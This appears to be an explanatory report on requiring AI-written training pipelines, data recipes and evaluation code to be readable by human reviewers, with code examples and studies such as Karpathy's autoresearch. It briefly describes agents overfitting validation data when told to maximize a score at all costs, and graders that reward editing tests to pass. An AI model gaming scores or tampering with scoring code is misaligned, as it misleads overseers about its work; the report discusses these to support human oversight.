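# Requiring AI-Built Training Pipelines to Be Readable by Humans, and What It Costs in Capability

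## What an AI-built training pipeline is, and what the requirement asks

AI models such as Claude, Gemini and the GPT series are neural networks, which use very large arrays of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, a computer sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time over a great deal of data. The training pipeline is all the software used to turn data and computing power into a trained model, from the program that picks the training text to the one that scores the finished model.

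AI systems now write much of this software. In this report, the predecessor is the AI system that writes the pipeline, and the successor is the model that the pipeline trains. If the predecessor writes code that no person understands, people no longer know how the successor is made, even if an engineer approved every step. One proposed remedy is a legibility requirement, a rule that nobody may run a pipeline until it meets stated standards of structure, documentation and human understanding. Here, a pipeline is legible only if a competent human engineer can understand it, in a stated time and without AI help, well enough to say what it does and why.

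### The parts of a pipeline

Large language models go through two stages of training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In pretraining, the model learns from raw text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The pipeline has to supply both stages with material and instructions.

The pipeline starts with the data recipe, which is the program and settings that select, generate, filter, weight and order the training data. No one can read all the text used to train a large model, but a person can read the recipe and learn which kinds of text the successor will be trained on most and which will be left out. The recipe also shows whether an earlier model wrote part of the data and whether anyone tried to keep test questions out of it.

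The next part of the pipeline is the code for the model and the optimizer. The model code defines the structure of the network. The optimizer is the rule for changing the weights after each batch of examples to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model did on that batch. A reader can learn from this code what kind of computation the successor performs and what quantity training reduces, but very little about what the successor will know or how it will act.

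Settings are the numbers and switches that the code takes as given, such as how far each update moves the weights, how long the run lasts, and which software environment it uses. They are short but can matter more than the code around them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's 2026 account of how far it has automated its own work, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours by testing environment settings one at a time. Crashes are hard to miss, but a wrong setting that only makes the successor slightly worse, or slightly different, raises no alarm. A person reading the settings file has some chance of catching it if the file gives a reason for each value.

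Reward and grading code is used in the reinforcement learning stage, where the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. This code is the closest thing in the pipeline to a written definition of what the developers want, so it is worth checking for differences between what they wrote and what they want. For example, a grader for coding tasks that checks only whether the tests pass will reward a model equally for fixing the bug and for editing the tests so they pass.

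Evaluation code runs the trained model on benchmarks and safety tests. An error in this code misleads people about the model without changing the model itself. Someone reading the code can tell what a score means by checking which questions were included, how many attempts the model got, and whether another model graded the answers.

The training loop itself is thus a modest part of the pipeline. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk on how the coding-tool company Cursor trains its models, Robinson (2026) similarly says that a better model takes more than a larger training run, because feedback, evaluations, task generation and research agents have to improve together.

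### How much of this AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield's *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

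These percentages count code across a whole company, so they don't show how much of a training pipeline AI wrote. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a closer measure by tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of that work and AI is at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it. On the scale Anthropic borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, leading means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a human can do all of that without understanding the result.

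Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) defines the term modestly, as AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

The large labs publish little about how any single model was built. Recursive, a startup whose declared aim is self-improving superintelligence, has disclosed more. In October 2026 it released Flint, a coding model that runs on a laptop. Constantin (2026) reported the release in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*. In *Introducing Flint*, Recursive writes, slightly more cautiously, that its research system, the Eureka Machine, "helped develop nearly every part" of the stack, including data and training recipes. A small team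 of people and agents built Flint from scratch in under four months.

The Eureka Machine repeatedly proposes an idea, implements it, tests it and uses the result to choose what to try next, with several lines of work running in parallel. For Flint's architecture, it started from a design with 35 billion parameters (weights), of which 3 billion were active for each token (a word or piece of a word). After trying other configurations, it arrived at 40 billion parameters with 2.5 billion active.

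Later the system looked for ways to store the trained weights in fewer bits and, against common practice, cut the output layer to 4 bits. To recover accuracy, it added a round of training in which the compressed model learned from its own earlier responses, with the 16-bit version as teacher. The prompts came from a "self-discovered coreset", a small set of examples the system had chosen itself. The compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit version across Recursive's benchmarks.

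A reviewer would want different information about each of those two choices. Recursive gives a reason for compressing the output layer: with so few parameters active, that layer makes up a large share of the weights the computer must read for each token. An engineer can check that reasoning in a few minutes. The announcement doesn't explain how the system chose the coreset, which is part of a data recipe. Under a legibility requirement, somebody would have to write that explanation down.

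### Modular, documented, conventionally structured

Under the requirement, the pipeline must be modular, documented and conventionally structured. A modular pipeline is divided into parts with stated inputs and outputs, so that a person can understand one part without holding the others in mind. In a documented pipeline, each part has a written account beside it of what it does, why it is there and where its numbers came from. A conventionally structured pipeline uses the names, layouts and libraries that engineers in the field already know, so that readers can focus on whatever is unusual. It can still include a choice like Flint's 4-bit output layer, but the departure should be easy to spot and have an explanation attached.

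An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a pipeline counts documents of computer code three times as heavily as other documents when it works out the loss. A predecessor might write the step like this:

```python
w = 1 + 2 * (m[:, 7] > 0.5)
loss = (w * l).sum() / w.sum()
```

Or it might write this:

```python
CODE_WEIGHT = 3.0      # best of five values tried; see docs/code_weight.md
CODE_THRESHOLD = 0.5   # classifier score above which a document is code

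def weighted_loss(doc_losses, code_scores):
    """Average the loss over a batch, counting code documents more heavily."""
    is_code = code_scores > CODE_THRESHOLD
    weights = torch.where(is_code, CODE_WEIGHT, 1.0)
    return (weights * doc_losses).sum() / weights.sum()
```

The two versions compute the same number. A reader of the short one can see that something gets triple weight, but has to find out what fills column 7 of `m`, possibly in another file. If a later change reorders the columns, the pipeline will start to favor some other kind of document without crashing. The longer version still depends on someone passing in the right scores, but the name makes a mistake visible where it happens. The comment also points to a reason for the weighting, which the arithmetic doesn't show.

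Each condition in the definition of "legible" is needed. Without the time limit, nearly any program would qualify, because a patient engineer can eventually decipher two dense lines of code. A pipeline may have a hundred thousand lines, so the time needed to read them matters. If AI help were allowed, the reader might end up relying on an explanation from the same system that wrote the code. Anthropic's own standard is looser: code is good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it, with no time limit and no ban on asking Claude. Even by that standard, Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about Claude's code, though many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and reached rough parity by mid-2026.

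### Why review the process at all

One could test the finished model instead of requiring a readable pipeline. If the successor behaves well, it may seem not to matter how readable the code that produced it was.

One reason is that a flaw in a pipeline is easier to fix before the run, when it takes changing only a few lines. After the run, the flaw is in the weights, and Bodkin and colleagues note that removing it then means retraining, if anyone detects it at all. They argue this from how training works and offer no measurements, but the reasoning is hard to fault. Small trial runs catch many mistakes early, but only those that show at small scale and lower a score that somebody is watching.

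People also cannot read weights the way they read a program. An engineer can open a data filter and see that it removes a certain kind of text, but could not discover that the text was missing by inspecting the trained network in a comparable way. Testing depends on the pipeline too, because evaluation code produces the test results. If the predecessor wrote that code and nobody understood it, the evidence that the successor is fine comes from software that is open to the same suspicion as the rest of the pipeline.

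### Where the idea comes from

By March 2024, prominent researchers were calling for humans to stay involved when AI builds AI. That month, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese researchers, convened in Beijing and produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. They drew a red line at any AI that copies or upgrades itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, which includes an AI writing its successor's training pipeline. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers.

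The signatories did not define "approval", and most of the later argument depends on what that word means. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approval without comprehension is meaningless, so a company that wants to honor the statement has to keep people who understand what they approve. Others use broader language, such as Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote on December 4, 2026 that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A legibility requirement is one attempt to turn such language into something an inspector could check.

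The preference for understandable steps goes back to at least 2022, when Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, the organization behind the research assistant Elicit, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise those steps. In an outcome-based system, an optimizer tunes the whole system against a final result, and nobody needs to understand the steps in between. Stuhlmüller and Byun give ordinary programming and the James Webb Space Telescope as examples of trust in process. Programmers expect an algorithm to work because they have reasoned about what each function and line does. Engineers expected the telescope to work because it was made of well-understood modules and followed a well-understood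 deployment plan.

Stuhlmüller and Byun feared that capable systems would learn to game whatever outcome measure people gave them. They also conceded that tuning a system end to end nearly always improves any single metric, which raises the question of how much a readability requirement would reduce capability.

They were writing about AI systems themselves. A legibility requirement applies the idea to the pipeline that builds the system. The successor stays outcome-based, since training still tunes its weights against a score, but people must be able to follow the pipeline around it by reasoning. That gets harder when an AI finds the pipeline by search. The Eureka Machine keeps what tests well, so the pipeline too becomes a product of optimization against outcomes. Flint has 2.5 billion active parameters because, of the configurations tested, that one had the best projected mix of speed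 and coding performance. Human researchers often have no deeper reason for their own numbers, but whoever writes the rule has to decide whether "it won the search" counts as a reason. It probably should for a parameter count, if the record of the search is there to read, but it is much harder to accept for a filter that deletes a tenth of the training data.

### What reading the code cannot reveal

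A reviewer who understands every line of the pipeline still will not know how the successor will behave. In a 2025 passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell call a model's behavior "an emergent property", meaning that designers do not write it into the program and nobody can yet infer it from the code and the tuned parameters. For example, a reviewer can tell from the weighting function above that code documents count three times, but not whether the successor will write careful code or tell its users when it is unsure. That depends on the combined effect of billions of small updates made under that weighting.

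Modular structure in the code does not carry over into the trained model either. Ought's example is MuZero, a system that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. Its code has three components: one network turns observations into an internal state, another predicts how an action changes that state, and a third estimates the value of a position and the best moves. Training tunes all three together to earn reward, so the internal states need not correspond to anything a person would recognize, and someone who inspected the second network might not find a recognizable model of the game.

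A readable pipeline therefore lets people rule out certain causes of trouble, such as a rigged grader or an unknown data source, and shows them where to look when a model misbehaves. It does not let them predict how the model will behave. Bodkin and colleagues account for this limit in their proposal for an oral examination, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it without AI help. They expect these people to deeply understand the research's design and how the code behaves, but not to explain the root causes of a model's behavior or to understand deep learning better than the industry as a whole does. No existing pipeline, including those written by people, would meet a stricter standard.

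## Rules for training code that people can read

An inspector can measure whether training code is "modular" or "conventional" only after somebody decides which files the AI may change, how long a function may be, which libraries the code may call, and how much extra code a small gain is worth. Autoresearch, a small public project from March 2026, sets most of these rules in three files.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

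Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, wrote *autoresearch* (2026) so that an AI agent could improve the training of a small language model overnight. It opens with a joke about a future in which the code of AI research is a "self-modifying binary that has grown beyond human comprehension". He laid out the project itself so that people could follow it, and specified who may edit each file.

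Nobody edits `prepare.py`, which downloads the training text, sets the five-minute limit on each run, and contains the function that scores the model. The agent edits only `train.py` and may change anything in its roughly 630 lines, which hold the network, the optimizer, the settings and the training loop. A human writes `program.md`, the agent's instructions in plain English. Karpathy limits the agent to one file to keep "the scope manageable and diffs reviewable". A diff is the list of lines that a change adds and removes.

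The agent edits `train.py`, trains the model for five minutes and measures its validation bits per byte. This score is the model's total prediction error on held-out text, measured in bits and divided by the number of bytes in that text. If the score falls, the agent keeps the change, and otherwise it restores the previous version. Dividing by bytes makes the score independent of the size of the model's vocabulary, so the agent can compare different network designs fairly. The code may use PyTorch, the usual library for neural networks, and a few small packages.

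In the instructions, Karpathy also tells the agent that a small improvement is not worth ugly complexity. A gain of 0.001 that adds "20 lines of hacky code" is probably not worth keeping, but the agent should definitely keep the same gain if it comes from deleting code. Equal performance with less code also counts as an improvement.

Kahn (2026) reported in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran for two days, tried about 700 changes and kept 20. Karpathy then applied the same 20 to a model twice as deep. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

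Most changes of this kind are easy to read. An early session kept 15 of 83 changes, and those listed in Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* are mostly edits to a single number, such as halving the batch size or doubling one learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008. In a later round, Karpathy told the agent to take ideas from another speed-training project. The agent wrote new network components, and the time fell again, to 1.65 hours. Progress was evidently still possible with readable code, but nobody ran the same agent without the simplicity rule, so we don't know how much the rule limited progress.

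Only a sentence in the instructions protects `prepare.py` from changes. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a walkthrough of the code, found nothing that would stop the agent from removing the time limit or tampering with the scoring function. The instruction was enough in that case. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran about 100 similar agent sessions in 2026, dropped one routine check after hundreds of reports showed no cheating.

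Agents behave differently when given other instructions. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) normally kept the validation data out of the agents' reach and returned only a score. In a stress test, they gave the agents the data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had not seen. A legibility requirement should therefore specify that locked files be stored where the agent's account cannot write and checked for changes before each run.

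### Turning the simplicity rule into numbers

Karpathy left the word "probably" to the agent's judgment, and two reviewers could easily disagree about it. A rule that an inspector can apply needs a price per line. One possible procedure is:

1. Train the old and new versions five times each, with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). Compute the average gain and its standard error, a measure of how much that average would vary by chance.
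2. Count the net lines added. Leave out comments and blank lines, so that nobody saves lines by explaining less, but include lines in settings files.
3. If the change adds no lines, accept it unless the loss got worse by more than two standard errors.
4. If it adds lines, refuse it unless the gain exceeds two standard errors and the gain per line reaches the threshold.

A hypothetical change lowers the loss by 0.003 bits per byte and adds 20 lines. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and each version is run with five seeds, the standard error of the difference is 0.0008 × √(2/5), or about 0.0005. The gain is about six standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. It comes to 0.00015 per line, so a company with a threshold of 0.0001 would accept the change and one with a threshold of 0.0002 would reject it. Both would reject Karpathy's example, which gains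 0.00005 per line.

Past sessions can show whether a threshold is realistic. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes one in which the loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9773 over 89 experiments. If that session kept about 15 changes, as the early session of similar length did, each change lowered the loss by about 0.0014 on average. A change of that size could add 14 lines under a threshold of 0.0001 per line, or seven under a threshold of 0.0002.

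The test for noise matters more when an agent tries hundreds of things. About 2.3% of useless changes will pass a threshold of two standard errors by chance, or about 16 out of 700. Repeating the test on fresh seeds reduces the expected number that pass both times to below one. Karpathy's loop judged each change on a single run, and the benefit of a 5% warm-up (an initial period in which the learning rate rises) that one session kept did not reproduce later. The speed-up on the deeper model is good evidence that the 20 changes worked as a set, but not that each one helped. In Prime Intellect's sessions, agents measured the noise themselves in 62 of the roughly 100 runs instead of relying on the figure in their instructions, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

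An agent can also get bad code past the threshold by bundling it with good code. Suppose ten lines bring a gain of 0.005 and another 40 bring 0.0005. Together they average a gain of 0.00011 per line, which passes the lower threshold, though the 40 lines alone would fail badly. The rule should therefore allow only one idea per change. It also needs a cap on total length, because 20 acceptable changes of 20 lines each would add 400 lines to a 630-line file.

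Some people already give agents numerical limits. In a post that begins "new hobby", a programmer describes telling GPT-5.5 that each change must improve a benchmark by at least 10% and add at most ten net lines. Two fixed limits are simpler to check than a ratio, but they would rule out a 9% gain that deleted a hundred lines. Nanochat, the larger project that Karpathy cut down to make autoresearch, relies on judgment for its public speed record. A faster recipe must be readable, must not be "too esoteric or hacky", and must work at several model sizes. The last condition is worth copying because it filters out tricks that fit only one test.

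### What safety-critical programmers forbid

Keeping the editable code in one file will not work for a frontier training codebase, which Kahn describes as orders of magnitude bigger than Karpathy's 630 lines. Programmers of spacecraft and cars have dealt with larger code for decades, and *The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006) proposed ten rules for them. Holzmann led the software reliability laboratory at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Holzmann complained that most coding standards have well over 100 rules and little effect on what developers write, because software can thoroughly check few of the rules and nobody can review hundreds of thousands of lines by hand. So Holzmann's rules had to be few enough to remember and specific enough for software to check.

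The rules apply to the language C, and several ban entire programming techniques. Programmers may not use jumps or let a function call itself, so that a checking tool can trace every path through the program. Every loop needs a fixed upper limit to keep it from running forever. The program may not request more memory after start-up, because memory allocators behave unpredictably. Restrictions on pointers, variables that hold memory addresses, keep the flow of data traceable.

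Other rules are closer to ordinary good style. A function must fit on one printed page, about 60 lines, so that a reader can understand and verify it as a unit. Functions must average at least two assertions, which are tests of conditions that should always hold. Each variable should be visible in as little of the program as possible, to limit how much code could corrupt it. Functions must check their inputs and the values returned by the functions they call. The code must also pass a strict automatic checker every day with no warnings. If a warning is mistaken, the programmer rewrites the code that triggered it.

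The remaining rule limits C's preprocessor, which rewrites the program's text before compilation. Holzmann objected especially to switches that include or leave out code, since ten of them give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible programs to test. Ten on/off settings in a training pipeline also give 1,024 versions, but a company will run only one of them. It can set every switch before the review, delete the code that will not run, and give reviewers the rest.

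Pointers and memory allocation matter little in Python, the usual language for training code, because Python manages memory automatically. But Python code can replace a library function with another one while the program runs, which is similar to using a preprocessor. Someone who knows the library well would then be wrong about what the pipeline does. A legibility requirement should forbid such replacements outright.

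There is little evidence that such rules prevent defects. Holzmann reported "encouraging results" from experimental use at JPL, but gave no defect counts or costs. JPL later cited the ten rules in its own C standard, alongside the 2004 edition of MISRA C, a set of guidelines for critical systems. A NASA study of Toyota's electronic throttle software found at least 243 violations of the ten rules, according to Wikipedia's *The Power of 10*. That figure means little without knowing how many violations comparable software has or whether any of them caused a fault. Perforce's commercial checking tool enforces only seven of the ten rules, according to the company's *NASA Power of 10*. Holzmann's case for few, mechanical rules is persuasive, but none of this evidence shows that 60 lines is a better limit than 40 or 100.

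### Choices for a larger pipeline

The lock on `prepare.py` should extend to all reward and evaluation code. The predecessor may still write that code, but only in a separate pull request, which a person must approve before any run that depends on the code. Otherwise a single change could alter both the model and the code that tests it.

Developers can open more or less of the remaining code to changes. On one track of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Prime Intellect has also set agents to work on, competitors may change only the optimizer and related settings. This makes a review short but rules out gains from changes to anything else. Cutting the codebase to a minimum before the agent starts is also useful. Researchers did this in *Project Auto-World* (2026), which used an agent to make reasoning problems harder for a neural network. They then let the agent edit a single program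 and told it to keep the function in that program as simple as possible.

Modules should pass each other records with named fields. In the earlier example of a pipeline that weights computer code three times as heavily, the terse version read its scores from column 7 of a table. A rule on interfaces would require something like this:

```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class ScoredBatch:
    tokens: torch.Tensor       # documents x length, integer token ids
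    code_scores: torch.Tensor  # one per document, 0 (prose) to 1 (code)

    def __post_init__(self):
        assert len(self.code_scores) == len(self.tokens)
        assert ((self.code_scores >= 0) & (self.code_scores <= 1)).all()
```

A reader can now understand the weighting function without opening the file that computes the scores. If someone passes in scores on a different scale, the run stops instead of silently favoring the wrong documents. Checking every batch can slow training, but Holzmann lets programmers turn assertions off in performance-critical code after testing.

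Limits on code size should be based on the reading time the requirement allows. If an engineer can read and understand 300 lines an hour, a pipeline of 100,000 lines takes 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. At that rate, a company that allows four hours per module can permit about 1,200 lines in each, including its settings. The rate is an assumption, so a company should time its own engineers on its own code.

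Pipelines should use only libraries on an approved list, with fixed versions. A person should approve each addition, because a three-line call to a new library can bring in perhaps 10,000 lines of code that the pipeline's line count leaves out. Names should describe the quantity and include its unit, if it has one. Autoresearch has a setting called `WINDOW_PATTERN` with values such as "SSSL", where each letter sets whether a layer of the network looks back over a short or a long stretch of text. This shorthand is handy for people who know the code, but it needs a comment so that others can understand it.

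The last choice is to require standard components unless the author justifies a departure. Bertran and colleagues give some reason to think this is workable. An agent developed a language model with about 30 non-default choices. A second agent compressed the strategy into a short note, and fresh agents tried to rebuild the model from the note and the training data, without seeing the first agent's code. A 16-token note was enough to match the original, but an 8-token note was not. Across eight kinds of task, models rebuilt from 32-token notes came within 5% of the original's performance at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

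So good training code may be mostly standard parts plus a short list of departures that a person could review one by one. The readers in this experiment were copies of Claude with broad knowledge of machine learning, and the models were small, so a human reviewer of a frontier pipeline will need longer notes. The rule also needs an exception for optimized low-level code, because the specialized trainers that an agent wrote in *A-Train* (2026) ran 3.77 to 14.10 times as fast as tuned PyTorch versions.

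### Code that passes every limit and is still hard to follow

Besides length, the usual measure of code is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. It is roughly one plus the number of branches and loops. By both measures this code is excellent:

```python
for step in settings["steps"]:
    batch = STEPS[step["name"]](batch, **step["options"])
```

This code has two lines and a complexity of two. It runs the functions named in the settings file, in the order listed, so all the logic is in a file that most checkers ignore. Holzmann forbade function pointers, the C equivalent, because they keep tools from tracing which function calls which.

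Splitting functions can hide logic too. Suppose a 60-line function makes 12 adjustments to a batch of data. A programmer can split it into 12 five-line functions and a short one that calls them in order, which is usually an improvement. If each function instead calls the next, a reader must open all 12 to learn what happens. The function lengths and complexity scores are nearly the same in both cases.

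As agents extend their own code, it gets worse in ways that a simple check misses. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 AI models 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the model had to extend its earlier code to meet a new specification. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one project, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240. Duplicated code increased by 96%, but the density of violations of 137 rules against wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%, so a check of those violations alone would have missed the decline.

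Orlanski and colleagues did not add their measures into a single score, because code can become repetitive without becoming tangled, and vice versa. They measured tangling by erosion, the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 public Python projects.

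This score works for comparing code that wasn't written to improve it, but it would be easy to satisfy as a condition for approval. A 100-line function with a complexity of 24 has a mass of 240, all of which counts toward erosion. Splitting it into three functions with complexities of 8 or 9 brings that contribution to zero, even if the three share so many variables that nobody can understand one without the others. An agent that keeps trying until a change passes is likely to find such splits.

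Asking for clean code helps only partly. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the number of stages it solved completely also fell, from 29 of 196 to 18. GPT-5.4 solved three fewer stages and GPT-5.3 Codex solved no fewer, so the loss may be partly noise. In most cases the code started cleaner but then got worse at about the same pace as without the prompt. Newer models may write better code. Still, Karpathy's simplicity rule had to hold for only a couple of days in one small file, while a company would rely on it for months.

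Exceeding the limits should be grounds for refusing a change, but staying within them should never be enough for approval. Before a change is approved, an engineer could use the planned run's settings to list which functions will run and in what order, opening no more than a set number of files. The chain of 12 functions would probably fail that test, while the version that lists its 12 calls in one place would pass.

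## Rules for data recipes that people can read

The limits on training code apply to data recipes too, but a recipe can meet all of them and still be impossible to judge. A line such as `if score < 0.4: drop(document)` is easy to read, but it could delete 1% of the training text or most of it. A reader can't tell which without knowing where the score comes from and how the documents score. Rules for recipes therefore also have to cover what each step does to the data.

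AI systems can already write entire recipes. *DataChef* (2026) describes a language model, trained by reinforcement learning, that takes a task and the available datasets and writes a recipe for training another model.

### What a recipe should state

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) began standard documentation for training data by proposing that every dataset come with a written account of its purpose, contents, collection, recommended uses, distribution and maintenance. Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying this internally, and Google researchers followed with model cards, which document trained models. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) lists several similar formats, including one modeled on nutrition labels, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes extra questions about security. Some laws now require developers to describe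 their training data.

In practice, datasheets are weakest where a reviewer of recipes needs them most. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined the documentation of 100 popular datasets. Advice on using the data was the most common content, while most of the documentation had very little on how anyone had generated or maintained it. A datasheet also describes a finished dataset to its users. A reviewer needs an account of the program that will make the dataset, while there is still time to change it. That account should state:

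- each source, with a version or download date, so that another engineer could fetch the same files;
- for synthetic data, the model that wrote it, the full prompts, and the material the model started from;
- each filter's rule and threshold, and the share of tokens it removes, both alone and at its place in the sequence;
- the mixture weights, and how many times the successor will see each source as a result;
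- the order of the data, including any change of mixture late in the run;
- a reason for each choice, with the alternatives that lost and the size of the models used to compare them.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) shows what a good recipe entry for a filter looks like. The FineWeb team compared many text properties in a better and a worse web dataset, and set thresholds where the worse one had more documents. One filter drops documents in which at most 12% of lines end with punctuation, which removes 10.14% of tokens. Another drops documents with at least a tenth of their characters in duplicated lines, which removes 12.47%. A third drops documents made up mostly of short lines, which removes 3.73%. These shares add up to 26%, but the filters together remove only about 22% because some documents fail more than one. If the recipe gave only the share each filter removed in sequence, the overlap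 would be counted under whichever filter ran first. The three filters raised the overall benchmark score by about 1% in test runs on 28 billion tokens, so the recipe can also include a measured reason for using them.

The reason has to mention model size because a filter that helps a small model can make a large one worse. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample beat all five, given enough passes over the data. They estimate that the full 240-trillion-token archive might overtake a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, far more than any known training run. The result therefore doesn't count against most filters for now, but evidence that a filter helped a small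 model is weak support for using it in a large run, especially one that repeats its data.

Requiring an AI to state a recipe as named fields need not hinder it. In Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, agents chose data sources, generation prompts, mixture ratios and training settings from explicit options. When the researchers removed this structure and the ready-made workflow that came with it, the average score fell from 45.3 to 34.5 on a small model and from 53.8 to 40.3 on a larger one, though some of that loss may be due to the missing workflow. He, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlow-Harness*, had Claude build data pipelines either as free-form scripts or from a platform's standard components. The scripts passed 94.2% of trials when Claude could read the platform's code, and the component version passed 93.3%.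 The component version passed only 83.3% without written guidance on combining the components, so a company that restricts its agents to standard components should also provide that guidance.

### An invented mixture

Suppose a predecessor proposes to train its successor on 2,000 billion tokens from six sources. The table gives each source's size in billions of tokens, before and after each filter. For web pages, the first two filters leave shares that match those Mohri and colleagues measured on Common Crawl.

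| Source | Raw | After language filter | After quality rules | After removing duplicates | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 10,000 | 2,820 | 1,300 | 900 | 50% | 1.1 |
| Computer code | 900 | 900 | 540 | 300 | 20% | 1.3 |
| Scientific papers | 120 | 110 | 100 | 90 | 9% | 2.0 |
| Books | 60 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 6% | 3.0 |
| Encyclopedias | 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1% | 4.0 |
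| Problems written by the predecessor | 400 | 400 | 160 | 140 | 14% | 2.0 |

A reviewer can learn a lot from this in ten minutes. Problems written by the predecessor make up 14% of the successor's training text but only 9.5% of the filtered text, so somebody chose to give them extra weight. The language filter matters most, since on web pages alone it removes 7,180 billion tokens, or 62% of all the raw text. The successor will train on each encyclopedia article four times.

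The table is no help with some of the more worrying questions. The quality rules reject 60% of the predecessor's problems, perhaps because the solutions are wrong, or perhaps because the problems are too hard for the program that checks them. In the second case the successor would practice mostly on easy ones. The reviewer also can't tell whether the language filter drops English pages that quote a lot of Spanish, whether any synthetic problems resemble test questions, or why the weight is 14%. Some of the answers belong in an entry for the source:

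```yaml
worked_problems:
  generator:   predecessor v7, temperature 0.8
  prompt:      prompts/worked_problems_v4.txt
  starts_from: textbook_questions, March 2026 version
  filter:      drop if fewer than 3 of 5 new solutions agree
  removes:     60% of tokens; 85% of geometry
  order:       second half of the run only
  weight:      14%; best of 7, 14 and 21% on a 1B model
```

The reviewer now knows that the filter applies an agreement test, which hard problems often fail, and that it removes most of the geometry problems. The reviewer should also read the whole prompt, because it may contain instructions about tone or opinions that token counts would not show.

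### When a neural network picks the data

The filters in this example are stated rules. In learned selection, a trained model scores or weights each document, and the recipe favors the documents it rates highly. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that learns the scores from their effect on training:

1. Start with a scorer, a network of 50 million parameters that reads a document and outputs a number. Also start eight language models of 400 million parameters each.
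2. Score a batch of documents and turn the scores into weights that add up to one. Document *i* with score *sᵢ* gets the weight exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*). In a batch of two, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12.
3. Update each language model on the batch, so that documents with more weight change it more. Do this twice.
4. Measure the loss of the updated models on held-out text.
5. Work backward through both updates to calculate how a small change in the scorer would have changed that loss, then adjust the scorer to reduce it.
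6. Repeat for thousands of rounds, restarting the language models now and then so that the scorer sees models at different stages of training.

To train a new model, the pipeline scores a large batch, drops the lowest-scoring share and trains on the rest.

On the Pile, a public text collection with little filtering, this saved up to 46.6% of the compute that a one-billion-parameter model needed to match one trained on the unfiltered data. That figure includes the compute for running the scorer but not for training it, which took about 58% as much compute as training one such model. A company could spread the scorer's training compute over many later models.

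The gain over hand-written filters is much smaller. On C4, a web dataset that people had already cleaned with such filters, the best scorer dropped only 10% of the data. The billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five tests rose from 48.1% to 48.9%, but its predictions of Wikipedia text got slightly worse. Calian and colleagues also used a less-filtered version of C4, which allows a rough comparison. On that version, the scorer raised average accuracy from 41.9% to 42.4%, while the hand-written filters raised it to 48.1%. The comparison puts the scorer at a disadvantage because it was learning to help models predict more of the same messy text, not to answer test questions.

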